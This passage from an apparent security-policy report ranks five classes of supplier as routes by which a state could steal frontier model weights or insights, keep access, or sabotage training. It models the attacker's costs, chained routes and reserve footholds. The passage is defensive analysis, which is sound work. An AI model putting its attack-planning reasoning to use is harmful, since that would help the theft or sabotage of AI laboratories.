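The table covers attacks through the supplier itself. An attacker who only exploits a flaw in the supplier's product risks less, mainly the flaw and the tools used with it. The entries are judgements, based partly on the cases already described.

| Class | What the attacker would probably lose | What he might keep | How hard the loss is to replace |
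|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | A stolen maintainer's account or a trusted false identity, and the tampered release | Credentials he has already stolen | Easy for a stolen account; years for a trusted identity |
| Driver | A foothold in the chip maker's build or signing systems | The driver's source code | Very hard, because few companies make advanced AI chips |
| Firmware | A foothold at the manufacturer, and malicious code written for particular hardware | Access to machines that nobody has examined; source code | Very hard, because other hardware may need different code |
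| Cloud control plane | Stolen keys or administrators' accounts, and with them access to every customer | Data he has already copied | Hard, because the provider will probably change how it manages keys |
| Developer SaaS | Stolen accounts and access keys, or a foothold at the provider | Code, discussions and credentials that nobody has replaced | Easy for a customer's account; hard for the provider itself |

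A supplier that reaches many laboratories is harder for an attacker to replace. A state that loses its foothold in one open-source package can choose from thousands of others that the same laboratories use. If it loses its foothold at NVIDIA, no other chip maker gives it access to the same four laboratories, and NVIDIA will be searching its systems for further intruders. A state should therefore be more reluctant to risk a foothold at NVIDIA than one in a minor package, even if both took the same effort to gain.

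An attacker would also lose some kinds of access faster than others. A cloud provider can cancel a stolen key for all its customers at once, as Microsoft did in June 2023. Laboratories would have to repair firmware machine by machine, so an attacker might keep some access for weeks. But the first confirmed case of malicious firmware in an AI cluster would probably lead every laboratory to inspect its own firmware, which could expose unrelated operations, including other states'.

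### Access by legal order

A government with authority over a supplier may be able to demand what another state would have to steal. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities use a warrant or similar order to obtain data that American providers hold, even on servers abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Since September 2021, China has also required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to a government ministry within two days. The ministry learns of some flaws before customers can install a fix, without having to find or buy them. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign attacker, and RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect model weights in countries whose intelligence services have used state power at home.

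NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and GitHub are American companies, so the United States could seek some kinds of access to their customers' data through the courts, whereas China would have to break in. The United States could seek Chinese developers' data in the same way, to the extent that they depend on American products. China has comparable power over its own cloud providers and over companies that make server components in China.

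An order to hand over data is easier to obtain than one to change a product. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after an outside party gave it another way in. Legal access doesn't use up a zero-day or require a false identity, but the supplier's lawyers and some of its engineers have to know about it, and any of them may object or talk. Some governments have avoided this problem by secretly owning the supplier, as American and West German intelligence did with the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG.

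If such access becomes public, the damage falls largely on the government's own industry. Axelrod and Iliev describe a comparable case outside computing. China, which controlled 97 percent of the world's rare earth exports, stopped exporting them to Japan in September 2010 during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere so that China could not do the same again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for higher stakes. A government that openly turned its chip makers or cloud providers against foreign customers would likewise give those customers a strong reason to buy elsewhere.

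### AI systems that find flaws

AI systems that search software for flaws make it cheaper for a state to replace a lost zero-day, but they also help others find and fix the flaws it has stockpiled.

Finding software flaws appears to have become much cheaper. Pixee's *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026) reports that an AI system found a serious flaw in the website software WordPress for about $25 of computing, and values an exploit for it at $500,000. The newsletter *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) reports that the start-up depthfirst spent about $1,000 to find 21 unknown flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. These are weak sources, since Pixee sells security products and both figures leave out the people who chose the targets and checked the results. Exploits also take less time to write. Ablon and Bogart found a median of 22 days, while Reuters' *AI-discovered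 bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* states that AI models can now produce one in hours. Attackers have begun to benefit. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* reports that in May 2026 Google described the first publicly documented zero-day exploit built with AI help, and attributes the exploit to a criminal group.

Stored flaws are also being found faster. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. *Examine Your Assumptions* reports that in August two teams, using AI models from different companies, found them independently within days of each other.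 Any state that had been saving those flaws would have lost most of their value when the fix came out in October. Even a hint can now be enough to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found one before the public fix, from only a rough idea of what it was about.

Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, however. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, which describes a programme to help open-source maintainers, acknowledges that maintainers have more reports to handle in the same limited time. The PHP fix took about two months, and Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow* says Amazon saw someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before they became public.

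It is also unclear how often different searchers find the same flaws. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 compared 14,090 findings from its AI search of open-source software with public records and found 85 matches, or 0.6 percent. Most of the matching flaws became public two to eight weeks after Unit 42 found them. Unit 42 takes the matches as a sign that many organisations are now searching the same code. But the low share could equally mean that the code contains so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one. If so, a stored flaw might still remain usable for years. Other searchers may also have found many of the unmatched flaws and not yet published them.

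So far, attackers are using more zero-days. Google counted 90 in 2025, according to Charrier and colleagues, within the range of 60 to 100 seen in the previous four years. Help Net Security reports that Google's monthly average rose from eight in 2025 to 11 in 2026, a rate that would bring the 2026 total to about 132. If faster expiry were the stronger effect, attackers should eventually run short, but there is no sign of this yet.

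This evidence weakly favours cheaper replacement. Attackers may be hurrying to use old flaws before others find them, which would raise the count for a time and then lower it. Defenders may also have become better at noticing zero-days. The count is weak evidence about states in particular, because in 2025 Google attributed more zero-days to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups. The experts Reuters interviewed disagreed about whether AI would lead to many more attacks. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, told Reuters that the flaws AI finds tend to be hard to exploit. Cheaper replacement probably matters more to a state that uses flaws soon after finding them, and earlier expiry to one that stores them for years. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) already argues that the United States must change how it decides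 which flaws to keep.

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, both effects give a state reason to act sooner. If the driver flaw's persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and its stealth from 0.4 to 0.2, its value falls from 5.77 to 4.27 and the best policy is to use it at once, however low the stakes. If persistence and stealth stay the same but the state can replace a lost flaw for 1 unit of value, it loses at most 1 from discovery instead of 5.77, so again it has no reason to wait.

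Anyone can search a framework's source code, so a flaw that an attacker is saving there should be found and fixed soonest. Google counted 212 flaws disclosed in 2026 in software that serves AI models, including vLLM. Flaws in drivers, firmware and cloud systems should last longer because outsiders often lack the source code. A state that has stolen such code, as the F5 intruder did, can search it with AI while most of its competitors cannot. But the supplier can search the same code and may fix the flaws it finds before the state can use them.

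Some attacks don't need a zero-day. Searchlight Cyber (2026), whose researcher found the WordPress flaw, reports that attackers exploited it less than two days after the fix came out. An attacker loses almost nothing when a flaw that is already public stops working. A laboratory that tests each update for weeks before installing it protects itself against tampered releases but leaves known flaws open for longer.

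AI is less help to an attacker in replacing a trusted position lost inside a supplier. It could write useful code changes like those that earned Jia Tan the trust of other developers, and one person could probably use it to run several false identities at once. But maintainers would still take time to trust each identity, and a state that lost its access to a chip maker would have to get back in while the company was looking for intruders.

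## Combining the criteria into a ranking

The simplest way to combine reach, privilege, secrecy and cost is to score each supplier from 1 to 10 on every criterion and add up the scores. Suppose a state wants to steal model weights and compares an online repository that holds only public code with the driver for an AI chip. It might give the repository 10 for reach, 1 for privilege (access to the weights), 7 for secrecy and 9 for cost, where a higher score means a cheaper attack. The driver might get 8, 7, 7 and 2. The repository would rank higher, with 27 points to the driver's 24, although it contains no weights.

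Adding the scores gives the wrong ranking here because a theft succeeds only if every step works. If a repository doesn't lead to the weights, it is no more useful to the attacker when five laboratories use it than when one does, so the 10 for reach should add nothing to its score. Giving access a higher weight hides the problem but doesn't fix it. If access counted double, the driver would outscore the repository by 31 to 28, but the repository would still outscore a product that got 5 on everything and did offer a way to the weights.

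### CARVER and other sums

The best-known additive method is CARVER, which special-operations planners use to choose what to attack. The U.S. Army's *Target Analysis Process* explains the six factors that the letters stand for: criticality (how much the target matters), accessibility (whether a team can reach it), recuperability (how long the enemy needs to repair or replace it), vulnerability (whether the team has the means to damage it), effect (the wider consequences, wanted or not) and recognizability (how easily a team can identify it). Planners score each target from 1 to 10 on every factor, add the scores and attack the targets with the highest totals first.

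A target that a team cannot reach still scores 1 or 2 for accessibility. If it scored 10 on the other five factors, it would total at least 51 points out of 60 and rank above a target that scored 8 on all six, which totals 48. Army planners would presumably cross out an unreachable target, and they can send a reconnaissance team to check. Adding scores does little harm once every target on the list has passed such a check. For AI suppliers, though, checking takes most of the effort, because outsiders seldom know which products lead to anything valuable.

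The FDA's *CARVER + Shock Primer* (2009) adapts the method for people who protect the American food supply. It adds a seventh attribute, shock, for the combined health, psychological and economic impact of an attack. Before scoring, a team must decide which outcome it fears and what kind of attacker it has in mind. The FDA assumed that terrorists want to kill as many people as possible, and acknowledges that this assumption strongly affects the scores. A ranking of AI suppliers also depends on the attacker's goal, so each goal needs a separate ranking.

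The same score can also mean different things on different scales. A recuperability score of 9 or 10 means an outage of more than a month on the U.S. Army's scale, but more than a year on the FDA's. A six-week outage therefore gets 9 or 10 on the Army's scale and 3 or 4 on the FDA's.

The FDA's criticality scale is roughly logarithmic, because two more points stand for about ten times as many deaths. Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the original quantities, so adding the scores would work if every factor had a logarithmic scale. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one impossible step would reduce any total to minus infinity. CARVER's lowest score is 1, which high scores on other factors can offset.

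The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes that compare countries, calls the flaw in adding scores "full compensability", meaning that high values on some indicators make up for poor values on others. In its example, a country with the values 21, 1, 1 and 1 gets the same total, 24, as a country with 6, 6, 6 and 6. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four values and takes the fourth root, gives the first country 2.14 and the second 6. Raising one of the 1s to 2 increases the first country's result by 19 percent, while raising a 6 to 7 increases the second's by only 4 percent. An attacker also gains most by improving his weakest step, which is one reason to combine suppliers.

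The OECD adds that summing indicators is valid only if the trade-off between any two doesn't depend on the others. The criteria for ranking AI suppliers don't meet this condition, because a state might spend a lot to reach four laboratories instead of one, but only if the supplier's product gives access to what the state wants.

Multiplying the scores would penalise a weak step, but it would wrongly treat them as quantities when they show only which of two things ranks higher. In the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with "Risk Scores"*, Jones, who created a method for quantifying risk, warns against multiplying such ordinal scores. An 8 for secrecy is better than a 4, but not necessarily twice as good. The calculation needs probabilities, even if they are guesses, because a 10 percent chance is twice a 5 percent chance.

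### Multiplying chances

An expected-value model multiplies the chances of all the necessary steps by the worth of the goal, and subtracts what the attempt is likely to cost:

*Value* = (*a* × *b* × *c* × *W*) − *K* − (*d* × *L*)

Here *a* is the chance of compromising the supplier, *b* is the chance that this opens a path to the asset, and *c* is the chance of staying hidden long enough to use the path. Each of these chances is conditional on the earlier steps having worked. *W* is the value of the goal, *K* is the resources the state spends whatever the outcome, *d* is the chance of discovery, and *L* is the value of the capabilities that discovery would destroy.

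If a supplier offers no path to the asset, *b* is zero and the state can only lose by attacking it, no matter how many laboratories use its product. When many laboratories use the product, *b* is higher if compromising any one of them is enough, and *W* is higher if each further laboratory adds to the gain. Defenders may discover an attack after it has succeeded, so *c* and *d* need not add up to one.

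*Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, by Buldas, Laud and colleagues, presents a similar model to help companies decide how much to spend on security. The attacker weighs his gains against his costs and expected penalties, and attacks only if the result is positive. In one example, he stands to gain $150,000, has a 10 percent chance of success and must spend $14,000. If he succeeds, he has a 1 percent chance of paying a $200,000 penalty, and if he fails, a 10 percent chance of paying $10,000. He would lose $100 on average, so a rational attacker would not attack. States rarely pay such penalties, so the model used here replaces them with lost capabilities.

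The next table uses invented numbers to compare an expensive route that gives deep access, such as tampering with a product at a chip maker, with a cheap route that gives shallow access, such as taking over a minor open-source package.

| | Costly, deep route | Cheap, shallow route |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of compromising the supplier | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a path to the asset | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Chance of staying hidden long enough | 0.5 | 0.3 |
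| Chance that all three steps work | 0.015 | 0.0075 |
| Cost in any case | 5 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss from discovery | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| Value if the goal is worth 1,000 | −2 | 5.4 |
| Value if the goal is worth 5,000 | 58 | 35.4 |

If the goal is worth less than 280, neither route is worth taking. The cheap route is the better choice between 280 and about 1,990, and the deep route is better above that. The deep route requires a more valuable goal because it is only twice as likely to succeed, while its expected costs are 17, compared with 2.1 for the cheap route.

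If one unit is $1 million, the deep route costs $5 million up front. An ordinary intelligence agency could afford that, but the deep route is the better choice only for a goal worth about $2 billion. RAND cites training costs of up to nearly $200 million for 2023 models, which would justify neither route. But a state that can't buy enough chips to train such a model might value the weights at far more than their training cost.

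The threshold is very sensitive to the guessed probabilities. It falls to about 660 if the chance of compromising the chip maker is 0.1 instead of 0.05, and rises to about 9,900 if that chance is 0.03. If the cheap route's chance of a path is 0.1 instead of 0.05, both routes are equally likely to succeed and the deep route is never the better choice. A more valuable goal favours the deep route only if that route is more likely to succeed overall.

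The option of repeating the cheap attack also weakens the case for the deep one. RAND points out that many attempts together are more likely to succeed than any one of them. Two independent attempts by the cheap route have a 1.49 percent chance of at least one success, almost equal to the deep route's 1.5 percent, and their expected costs total only 4.2. The deep route would be the better choice only if the goal were worth more than about 228,000.

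However, attempts on the same laboratory may not be independent. The 5 percent chance of a path might mean that one laboratory in twenty installs new releases carelessly. A second tampered release would then fail against a careful laboratory for the same reason as the first, and the state would need a different kind of route, which may be the deep one.

The expected value is an average, so it suits a state that runs many operations better than one planning a single attack. In this example, the deep route fails 98.5 percent of the time, even when it is the better choice. A leading cyber power can tolerate such failures because it can run a hundred or more standard operations each year. Officials who can approve only a few top-priority operations may insist on a higher chance of success.

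Nobody has published real values for these chances, so the rankings that follow use the model's logic without its numbers. They assume a foreign state with no legal power over the suppliers, and laboratories with roughly their present defences. A range such as 2–4 means that the evidence doesn't justify a finer order. Exact places can depend on the method. In the OECD's example index of countries' technology, Korea ranked fifth with equal weights and second with weights based on comparing the indicators in pairs.

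### Model weights

| Class | Place | Main reason | Confidence | What would change the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud control plane | 1 for weights in public clouds | It can copy stored weights and move them by ordinary transfers | Moderate | In a laboratory's own data centre, it would fall to 4–5 |
| Framework | 2–4 | It runs in the program that holds the weights, and an attacker can try again cheaply | Moderate | If new releases reached important machines without tests, it would rise to 1–2 |
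| Driver | 2–4 | It can read any program's memory, but chip makers are hard to compromise | Low | A state that already had a foothold at the chip maker would place it at 1–2 |
| Developer SaaS | 2–4 | It holds no weights, but it may hold credentials that lead to them | Low | If those credentials expired within minutes, it would fall to 5 |
| Firmware | 4–5 | Chip firmware can read weights but often cannot send them out | Moderate | A state with another way to move the data would place it at 2–3 |

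Cloud control planes rank first for weights held in public clouds because an intruder can use them to find the weights, open them and move them without getting malicious code onto the machines that run the model. This ranking applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing, but mostly not to Google, Meta and xAI, which rely more on their own data centres. Confidence in it is only moderate because no one is publicly known to have copied a frontier model through a control plane. The evidence comes from thefts of email and from a flaw that a researcher reported before any known attack.

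An attacker targeting a laboratory with its own data centre would mainly choose between a framework and a driver. RAND considered PyTorch, TensorFlow and CUDA (NVIDIA's software for programming its chips) unlikely to be secure because their dependencies can sprawl and they may be too flexible. Many leading AI companies use the Ray framework, and RAND describes flaws in it that let attackers compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Those attackers exploited copies of Ray that companies had already installed, so the case shows that a framework can give access to valuable assets, but not how easily someone could tamper with its releases.

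The published attacks on framework releases give less reason to rank frameworks first, because the attacks were short-lived and mostly took credentials. Frameworks therefore rank in the middle as a way to steal model weights, because an attacker can reach them more easily than drivers but is less likely to get from them to the weights.

A compromised driver is well placed to read the weights, but an attacker can sometimes get similar access without one. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let a malicious program extract private data from a GPU's memory, possibly including model weights. RAND also found that reports of serious flaws in GPU drivers continued at a high rate. A state that can exploit such a flaw from an ordinary program gains some of the access a compromised driver would give, without having to compromise the chip maker. It still has to get that program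 onto the machine, which may require compromising another supplier.

Even a very valuable goal may not justify a deep route such as firmware. If a firmware implant can read the weights but has almost no chance of sending them out, *b* stays close to zero, and even an enormous *W* may not put firmware first. Compromised drivers more often have a way to send the weights out because they can use the machine's own network connection.

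### Algorithmic insights

| Class | Place | Main reason | Confidence | What would change the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer SaaS | 1 | It already holds code, test results and discussions | Moderate | If the laboratory kept all of these in-house, it would fall to 3–4 |
| Cloud control plane | 2–3 | It can open stored code, backups and sometimes email | Moderate | If the laboratory stored its code and email elsewhere, it would fall to 3–4 |
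| Framework | 2–3 | It can take small files and credentials from engineers' machines | Moderate | If developer SaaS held little private material, it would rise to 1–2 |
| Driver | 4–5 | It runs beside the training code but rarely beside the discussions | High | A state about to lose its foothold anyway might use it at once |
| Firmware | 4–5 | It has the same limits, and sending data out is harder | High | An implant already present on engineers' machines would raise it to 3–4 |

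Insights take up much less data than weights, and more people need access to them. RAND explains that engineers who improve a model or make it run efficiently need to know its architecture, and that an attacker could get the architecture out over a network or through an engineer who remembers it. A copy-resistant interface can let staff use the weights without reading them in full, but it's harder to let engineers work on code without reading it.

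Developer SaaS therefore ranks first if a laboratory keeps its main private code with an outside supplier. At most three of the five laboratories appear to do so, since Google and Meta have their own main repositories. Even at Google and Meta, outside services may hold some discussions and plots of training runs. The TanStack attackers reached some of OpenAI's internal repositories without controlling an AI chip. Frameworks offer a similar route to engineers' machines, and they would become more attractive if developer services held less private material.

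Drivers and firmware both rank last, with high confidence. They could expose some training code, but a state would have to risk losing a foothold that is very hard to replace, and it can probably get the same material at less risk from another supplier. It may not need a supplier at all. In their study of algorithmic insights for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, six more than RAND lists for weights, and their experts worried most about human sources.

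The value of stolen insights depends on what the thief can do with them. Buldas and colleagues give an example in which a competitor steals a company's unfinished code and hopes to gain $6 million by releasing the product first. Turning the code into a product would cost about $1 million and succeed 90 percent of the time, so the code is worth about $4.4 million to the competitor, before the cost of the theft. A state with too few chips or engineers to use a training method should lower *W* in the same way. For suppliers that offer the same code, this reduces the amount worth risking on each but doesn't change their order.

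### Lasting access

| Class | Place | Main reason | Confidence | What would change the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud control plane | 1–3 | A stolen key can survive many clean-ups and keep opening new material | Moderate | Frequent replacement of keys would lower it to 3–4 |
| Firmware | 1–3 | It survives reinstallation, and few people inspect it | Low | Routine inspection would lower it to 4–5 |
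| Developer SaaS | 1–3 | It shows new methods as engineers develop them | Low | Better records of who reads the code would lower it to 3–4 |
| Driver | 2–4 | A tampered product returns with each installation and may reach four laboratories | Low | If few outsiders examined new releases, it would rise to 1–2 |
| Framework | 4–5 | Anyone can examine the code, and AI searches expose its flaws | Moderate | A trusted maintainer who did nothing suspicious for years would raise it to 2–4 |

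For lasting access, the chance of staying hidden matters most because the attacker has to escape notice every year. An intruder with an 80 percent chance of escaping notice each year has a 51 percent chance of lasting three years, while one with a 40 percent chance each year has only a 6 percent chance. A framework can therefore be a good route for a single theft but a poor one for lasting access.

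Firmware's high rank depends on whether implants are rare or just rarely found, which is unsettled. If they are rare because they are unreliable, firmware would be a poor choice for long-term access. The evidence from actual intrusions is stronger for cloud control planes and developer SaaS. The key that Storm-0558 stole from Microsoft stayed valid for years, and the intruder at F5, a technology supplier, kept long-term access.

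An attacker that can wait also gives up less by choosing a supplier that offers only limited access today. With credentials for a code repository, the attacker may learn which future model is worth stealing and where the laboratory will keep it, and can then decide whether to risk a rarer foothold to get it. Developer SaaS can therefore be valuable to the attacker even if no weights ever pass through it.

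### Sabotage and disruption

Open disruption and quiet sabotage need separate places in the ranking because stopping a laboratory's machines requires different access from corrupting a model unnoticed.

| Class | Place for open disruption | Place for quiet sabotage | Main reason | Confidence | What would change the places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1–2 | 1–3 | Every AI chip needs one, and small errors can look like ordinary training trouble | Moderate for disruption, low for sabotage | Fast return to a safe release would lower it for disruption; independent checks of results would lower it for sabotage |
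| Firmware | 1–2 | 2–4 | It can stop servers and may need repair machine by machine | Moderate for disruption, low for sabotage | Spare servers with different firmware would lower it for disruption |
| Cloud control plane | 2–3 | 3–5 | It can stop rented machines at once, but the provider can restore them centrally | Moderate for disruption, low for sabotage | Laboratories that own their data centres would place it at 4–5 for both |
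| Framework | 4 | 1–3 | A laboratory can return to an earlier release, but tampered code can change results | Moderate for both | Keeping an independent build would lower it for sabotage |
| Developer SaaS | 5 | 2–4 | Training can continue without it, but altered training code survives a reinstall | High for disruption, low for sabotage | Careful review of every code change would lower it for sabotage |

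CARVER is more useful for open disruption, because it was designed for attacks that damage or destroy. Its recuperability criterion separates the classes well. A laboratory might return to an earlier framework release within a day, which would score only 1 or 2 on the U.S. Army's scale. Repairing firmware on thousands of servers could take weeks and score 7 to 10. In the expected-value model, recovery time belongs in *W*, since a month-long outage is worth more to the attacker than an hour-long one.

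The FDA's version of CARVER also scores an attack by the share of the whole system's production that it damages, so stopping one factory scores lower when many others make the same food. By the same measure, an attack on NVIDIA's driver that left Google's chips running would score lower than one that stopped all five laboratories.

The expectation that states would use drivers and firmware only for highly valued goals fits open disruption best. Attacks through drivers and firmware can do damage that attacks through suppliers that are easier to compromise cannot, but the attacker would almost certainly lose the foothold afterwards and so would probably save it for a serious crisis.

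The order for quiet sabotage is much less certain. Frameworks may rank as high as drivers because they handle both the calculation and the software that compresses models. But such sabotage is unproven against frontier models, and developers may restart training if a model trains badly. In the ranking model, this uncertainty lowers *b* for every class, so it affects whether a state would attempt sabotage more than it affects the order of suppliers.

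### Chaining suppliers

Ranking classes singly understates what a state can do by combining them. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the theft requires further attacks. For example, a side channel (an unintended signal such as a chip's power use or sound) can reveal the small key that decrypts the weights, although many experts thought it infeasible to leak the full weights this way because so little data gets through.

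Buldas and colleagues describe how to calculate the value of such a chain. If every step is necessary, the attacker multiplies the steps' chances of success and adds their costs. If any one of several routes would suffice, he chooses the one with the best expected outcome. Because each extra step can fail, a chain seems worse than a single attack unless a second supplier provides something that the first lacks.

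A state that wants weights from a laboratory's cloud storage could go through the cloud provider or through a developer service. Using invented figures, suppose it has a 3 percent chance of compromising the cloud provider and then a 70 percent chance of reaching the weights, or 2.1 percent overall. Through the developer service, it has a 40 percent chance of breaking in, a 20 percent chance of finding a working cloud credential there and a 30 percent chance that the credential reaches the weights, or 2.4 percent overall. The longer route is slightly more likely to work, and if it were discovered, the state would lose an ordinary account instead of a rare foothold at a cloud provider.

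An attacker could reach the weights by compromising the cloud platform itself or by using the laboratory's own permissions on it, which he might obtain through developer SaaS. A state seeking weights could therefore attack developer SaaS first, even though cloud control planes rank higher when each supplier is considered separately. The LiteLLM attacker followed part of this pattern when he tried out stolen cloud credentials.

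A low-ranked supplier can still matter because an attacker may use it in a chain with others. A framework may bring malicious code onto a machine, and a flaw in the driver may then give that code access to other programs' memory. Either class of supplier alone might have little chance of exposing the weights. Defenders can stop the whole chain by making any necessary step impossible.

### Holding routes in reserve

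A state can also keep several separate routes and use another if one fails. In *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations*, Jürgenson and Willemson compare an attacker who tries every route at once with one who tries them in a fixed order. The second attacker skips attempts that can no longer affect the result, so he stops once he has succeeded or cannot succeed. They prove that the second attacker does at least as well on average as the first, and better if every attempt has a cost.

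Suppose a goal is worth 100, route A has a 30 percent chance of success and an expected cost of 2, and route B has a 40 percent chance and an expected cost of 10. Trying both at once gives a 58 percent chance of at least one success and an expected value of 46. Trying A first gives the same chance of success, but the state needs B only 70 percent of the time, so the expected value rises to 49. Trying B first gives an expected value of 46.8. A state that holds a foothold at a chip maker therefore has good reason to try a framework or a developer account before it risks that foothold.

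Reserves also help a state that has to wait. If a foothold has an 80 percent chance of surviving each year, it has a 51 percent chance of lasting three years, but the chance that at least one of three independent footholds lasts that long is 88 percent. The footholds should be in different classes, because the discovery of one firmware implant might lead every laboratory to inspect its firmware. Leading states can probably maintain such reserves. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital implants. These figures cover all kinds of targets and are not specific to AI laboratories.

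The advantage of trying routes in order depends on a failed attempt not affecting the next one. Jürgenson and Willemson assume this when they calculate the chances, but a laboratory that discovers a tampered package may also inspect its drivers and replace its cloud credentials. If the failure of the cheap route cuts the expensive route's chance of success from 40 to 20 percent, trying them in order is worth 35 in the example, while trying both at once is worth 46. A state that expects laboratories to react quickly may therefore use several routes at once, and a laboratory that has found one should look for others.

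## Whether past state operations fit the ranking

The ranking comes from reasoning about what a state ought to do, and past operations offer a partial check on it. The check is indirect because no state is publicly known to have gone through a supplier to copy a frontier model. It compares the suppliers that states have attacked for similar purposes with those the ranking predicts.

### Two collections of cases

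For its paper *Deep impact*, the American think tank Atlantic Council compiled a dataset of 161 software supply-chain attacks and disclosed flaws from ten years of public reporting. The paper treats 27 of them as state attacks, usually because somebody had publicly named a state. China accounts for 11, Russia for five, and North Korea and Iran for one each, though the evidence for the Iranian one is weak. The other nine appear to be three American operations, one each from India, Egypt and Vietnam, and three that the think tank could not assign to a country but thought too sophisticated for anyone except a state.

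The most common route is to take over the system that delivers a program's updates, so that customers install the malicious version themselves. Eight of the 11 Chinese attacks spread this way. In four of the five Russian attacks, the attackers first got into an account with permission to edit another company's application. Most of the programs were ordinary business software. In the Kingslayer case, for example, Chinese attackers tampered with a tool for Windows administrators and reached universities, banks, military organisations and telecommunications companies.

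The European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA, 2021) studied a shorter period, from January 2020 to early July 2021, and used a stricter rule, counting a case only if the attacker had struck both a supplier and a customer. Twenty-four cases qualified. In about two-thirds of them, the attackers went after the supplier's code, and in 58 percent they ultimately wanted customers' data. ENISA attributes about half of the attacks to "advanced persistent threat" groups, meaning skilled and patient attackers, but it includes some criminals among them. In ten cases, it names groups that researchers usually link to a government: China in five, Russia in three and North Korea in two.

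ENISA's rule leaves out some simple operations. The Russian group Sandworm spent three years exploiting outdated copies of Centreon, a program for monitoring IT systems, but ENISA excluded the campaign because nobody had broken into Centreon itself. It also excluded malicious packages that attackers had uploaded to public registries under familiar-looking names. Without such cases, attacks through suppliers look more elaborate than they often are. The Atlantic Council's broader count includes malicious apps that state groups placed in Google's app store.

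The two studies can also classify the same case differently. GoldenSpy was malicious code in tax software that a foreign technology company had to install to operate in China. The Atlantic Council lists it as a Chinese attack, but ENISA's entry for Aisino, the maker of the software, names no attacker.

None of ENISA's ten state-linked cases involves a chip driver, an AI framework or server firmware. The suppliers in those cases include an email-security service, a distributor of technology products, SolarWinds, and two certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of programs and websites. The other cases include three developer tools, among them the code-testing service Codecov, but ENISA names no attacker for them.

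### Stolen keys and popular packages

More recent threat reports describe attacks closer to the classes in the ranking. Microsoft (2025) reports that Silk Typhoon, its name for a Chinese espionage group, has turned to IT suppliers. From late 2024, the group used keys and passwords stolen from companies that manage privileged accounts, cloud applications and cloud data. These gave it access to the systems of the companies' customers, largely state and local governments and IT firms, so it did not have to tamper with a product or wait for anyone to install an update. The group searched for material on US government policy and law-enforcement investigations, among other subjects, and deleted records of its activity.

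Silk Typhoon broke into a victim's local network and from there into the victim's cloud accounts, where it copied email and files. Microsoft had not seen the group attack its cloud services directly. This supports the argument that a state may find it easier to reach cloud storage with someone's credentials than by compromising the cloud provider. However, the absence of observed attacks is only weak evidence, because Microsoft has an interest in how people see its cloud and learned of the Storm-0558 intrusion from a customer.

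North Korean attackers have concentrated on open-source packages. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links, with medium confidence, four compromised JavaScript packages to one group: typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk that September, and Axios in March 2026. The attackers gained access to the last three by deceiving a trusted maintainer. AWS cites Wiz's estimate that the debug and chalk releases affected roughly one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Google had attributed the Axios attack to UNC1069, but SC Media notes that this group overlaps with the one AWS names, so the two companies broadly agree.

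AWS believes the group wants money. AWS's security chief, CJ Moses, told reporters that a regime under sanctions earns more when its operations are more efficient, according to Defense One (2026). The ranking does not cover attacks made for money. A thief who wants cryptocurrency can profit from each additional victim, so a package with millions of users is a good target. North Korea's preference for popular packages is therefore poor evidence of which supplier a state would choose if it wanted to steal weights from a handful of laboratories.

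The reports also show that states have repeatedly used IT-management tools, which are not among the ranking's five classes. A laboratory that examined only those classes could overlook them. SolarWinds' Orion was one such tool, and Microsoft names remote-management products among Silk Typhoon's targets. These tools often have administrators' rights on many machines so that staff can monitor and repair them. A hosted tool is similar to developer SaaS, while one installed on a laboratory's servers may have nearly as much privilege there as a driver.

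### How goals differ between states

The next table compares the ranking with the best-documented operations of each state or group of states.

| State | Main goals in public cases | Typical route | Fit with the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Espionage; access to energy systems; disruption in Ukraine | Updates to business and IT-management software | Poor for disruption; the main products belong to none of the five classes |
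| China | Data from companies and governments | Hijacked updates; more recently, stolen keys | Fair for algorithmic insights and lasting access |
| North Korea | Money; earlier, disruption | Open-source packages and business software | The ranking has no place for money |
| United States and its allies | Long-term espionage; sabotage of Iran's centrifuges | Altered disk firmware; ownership of a supplier | Good for lasting access, but from very few cases |

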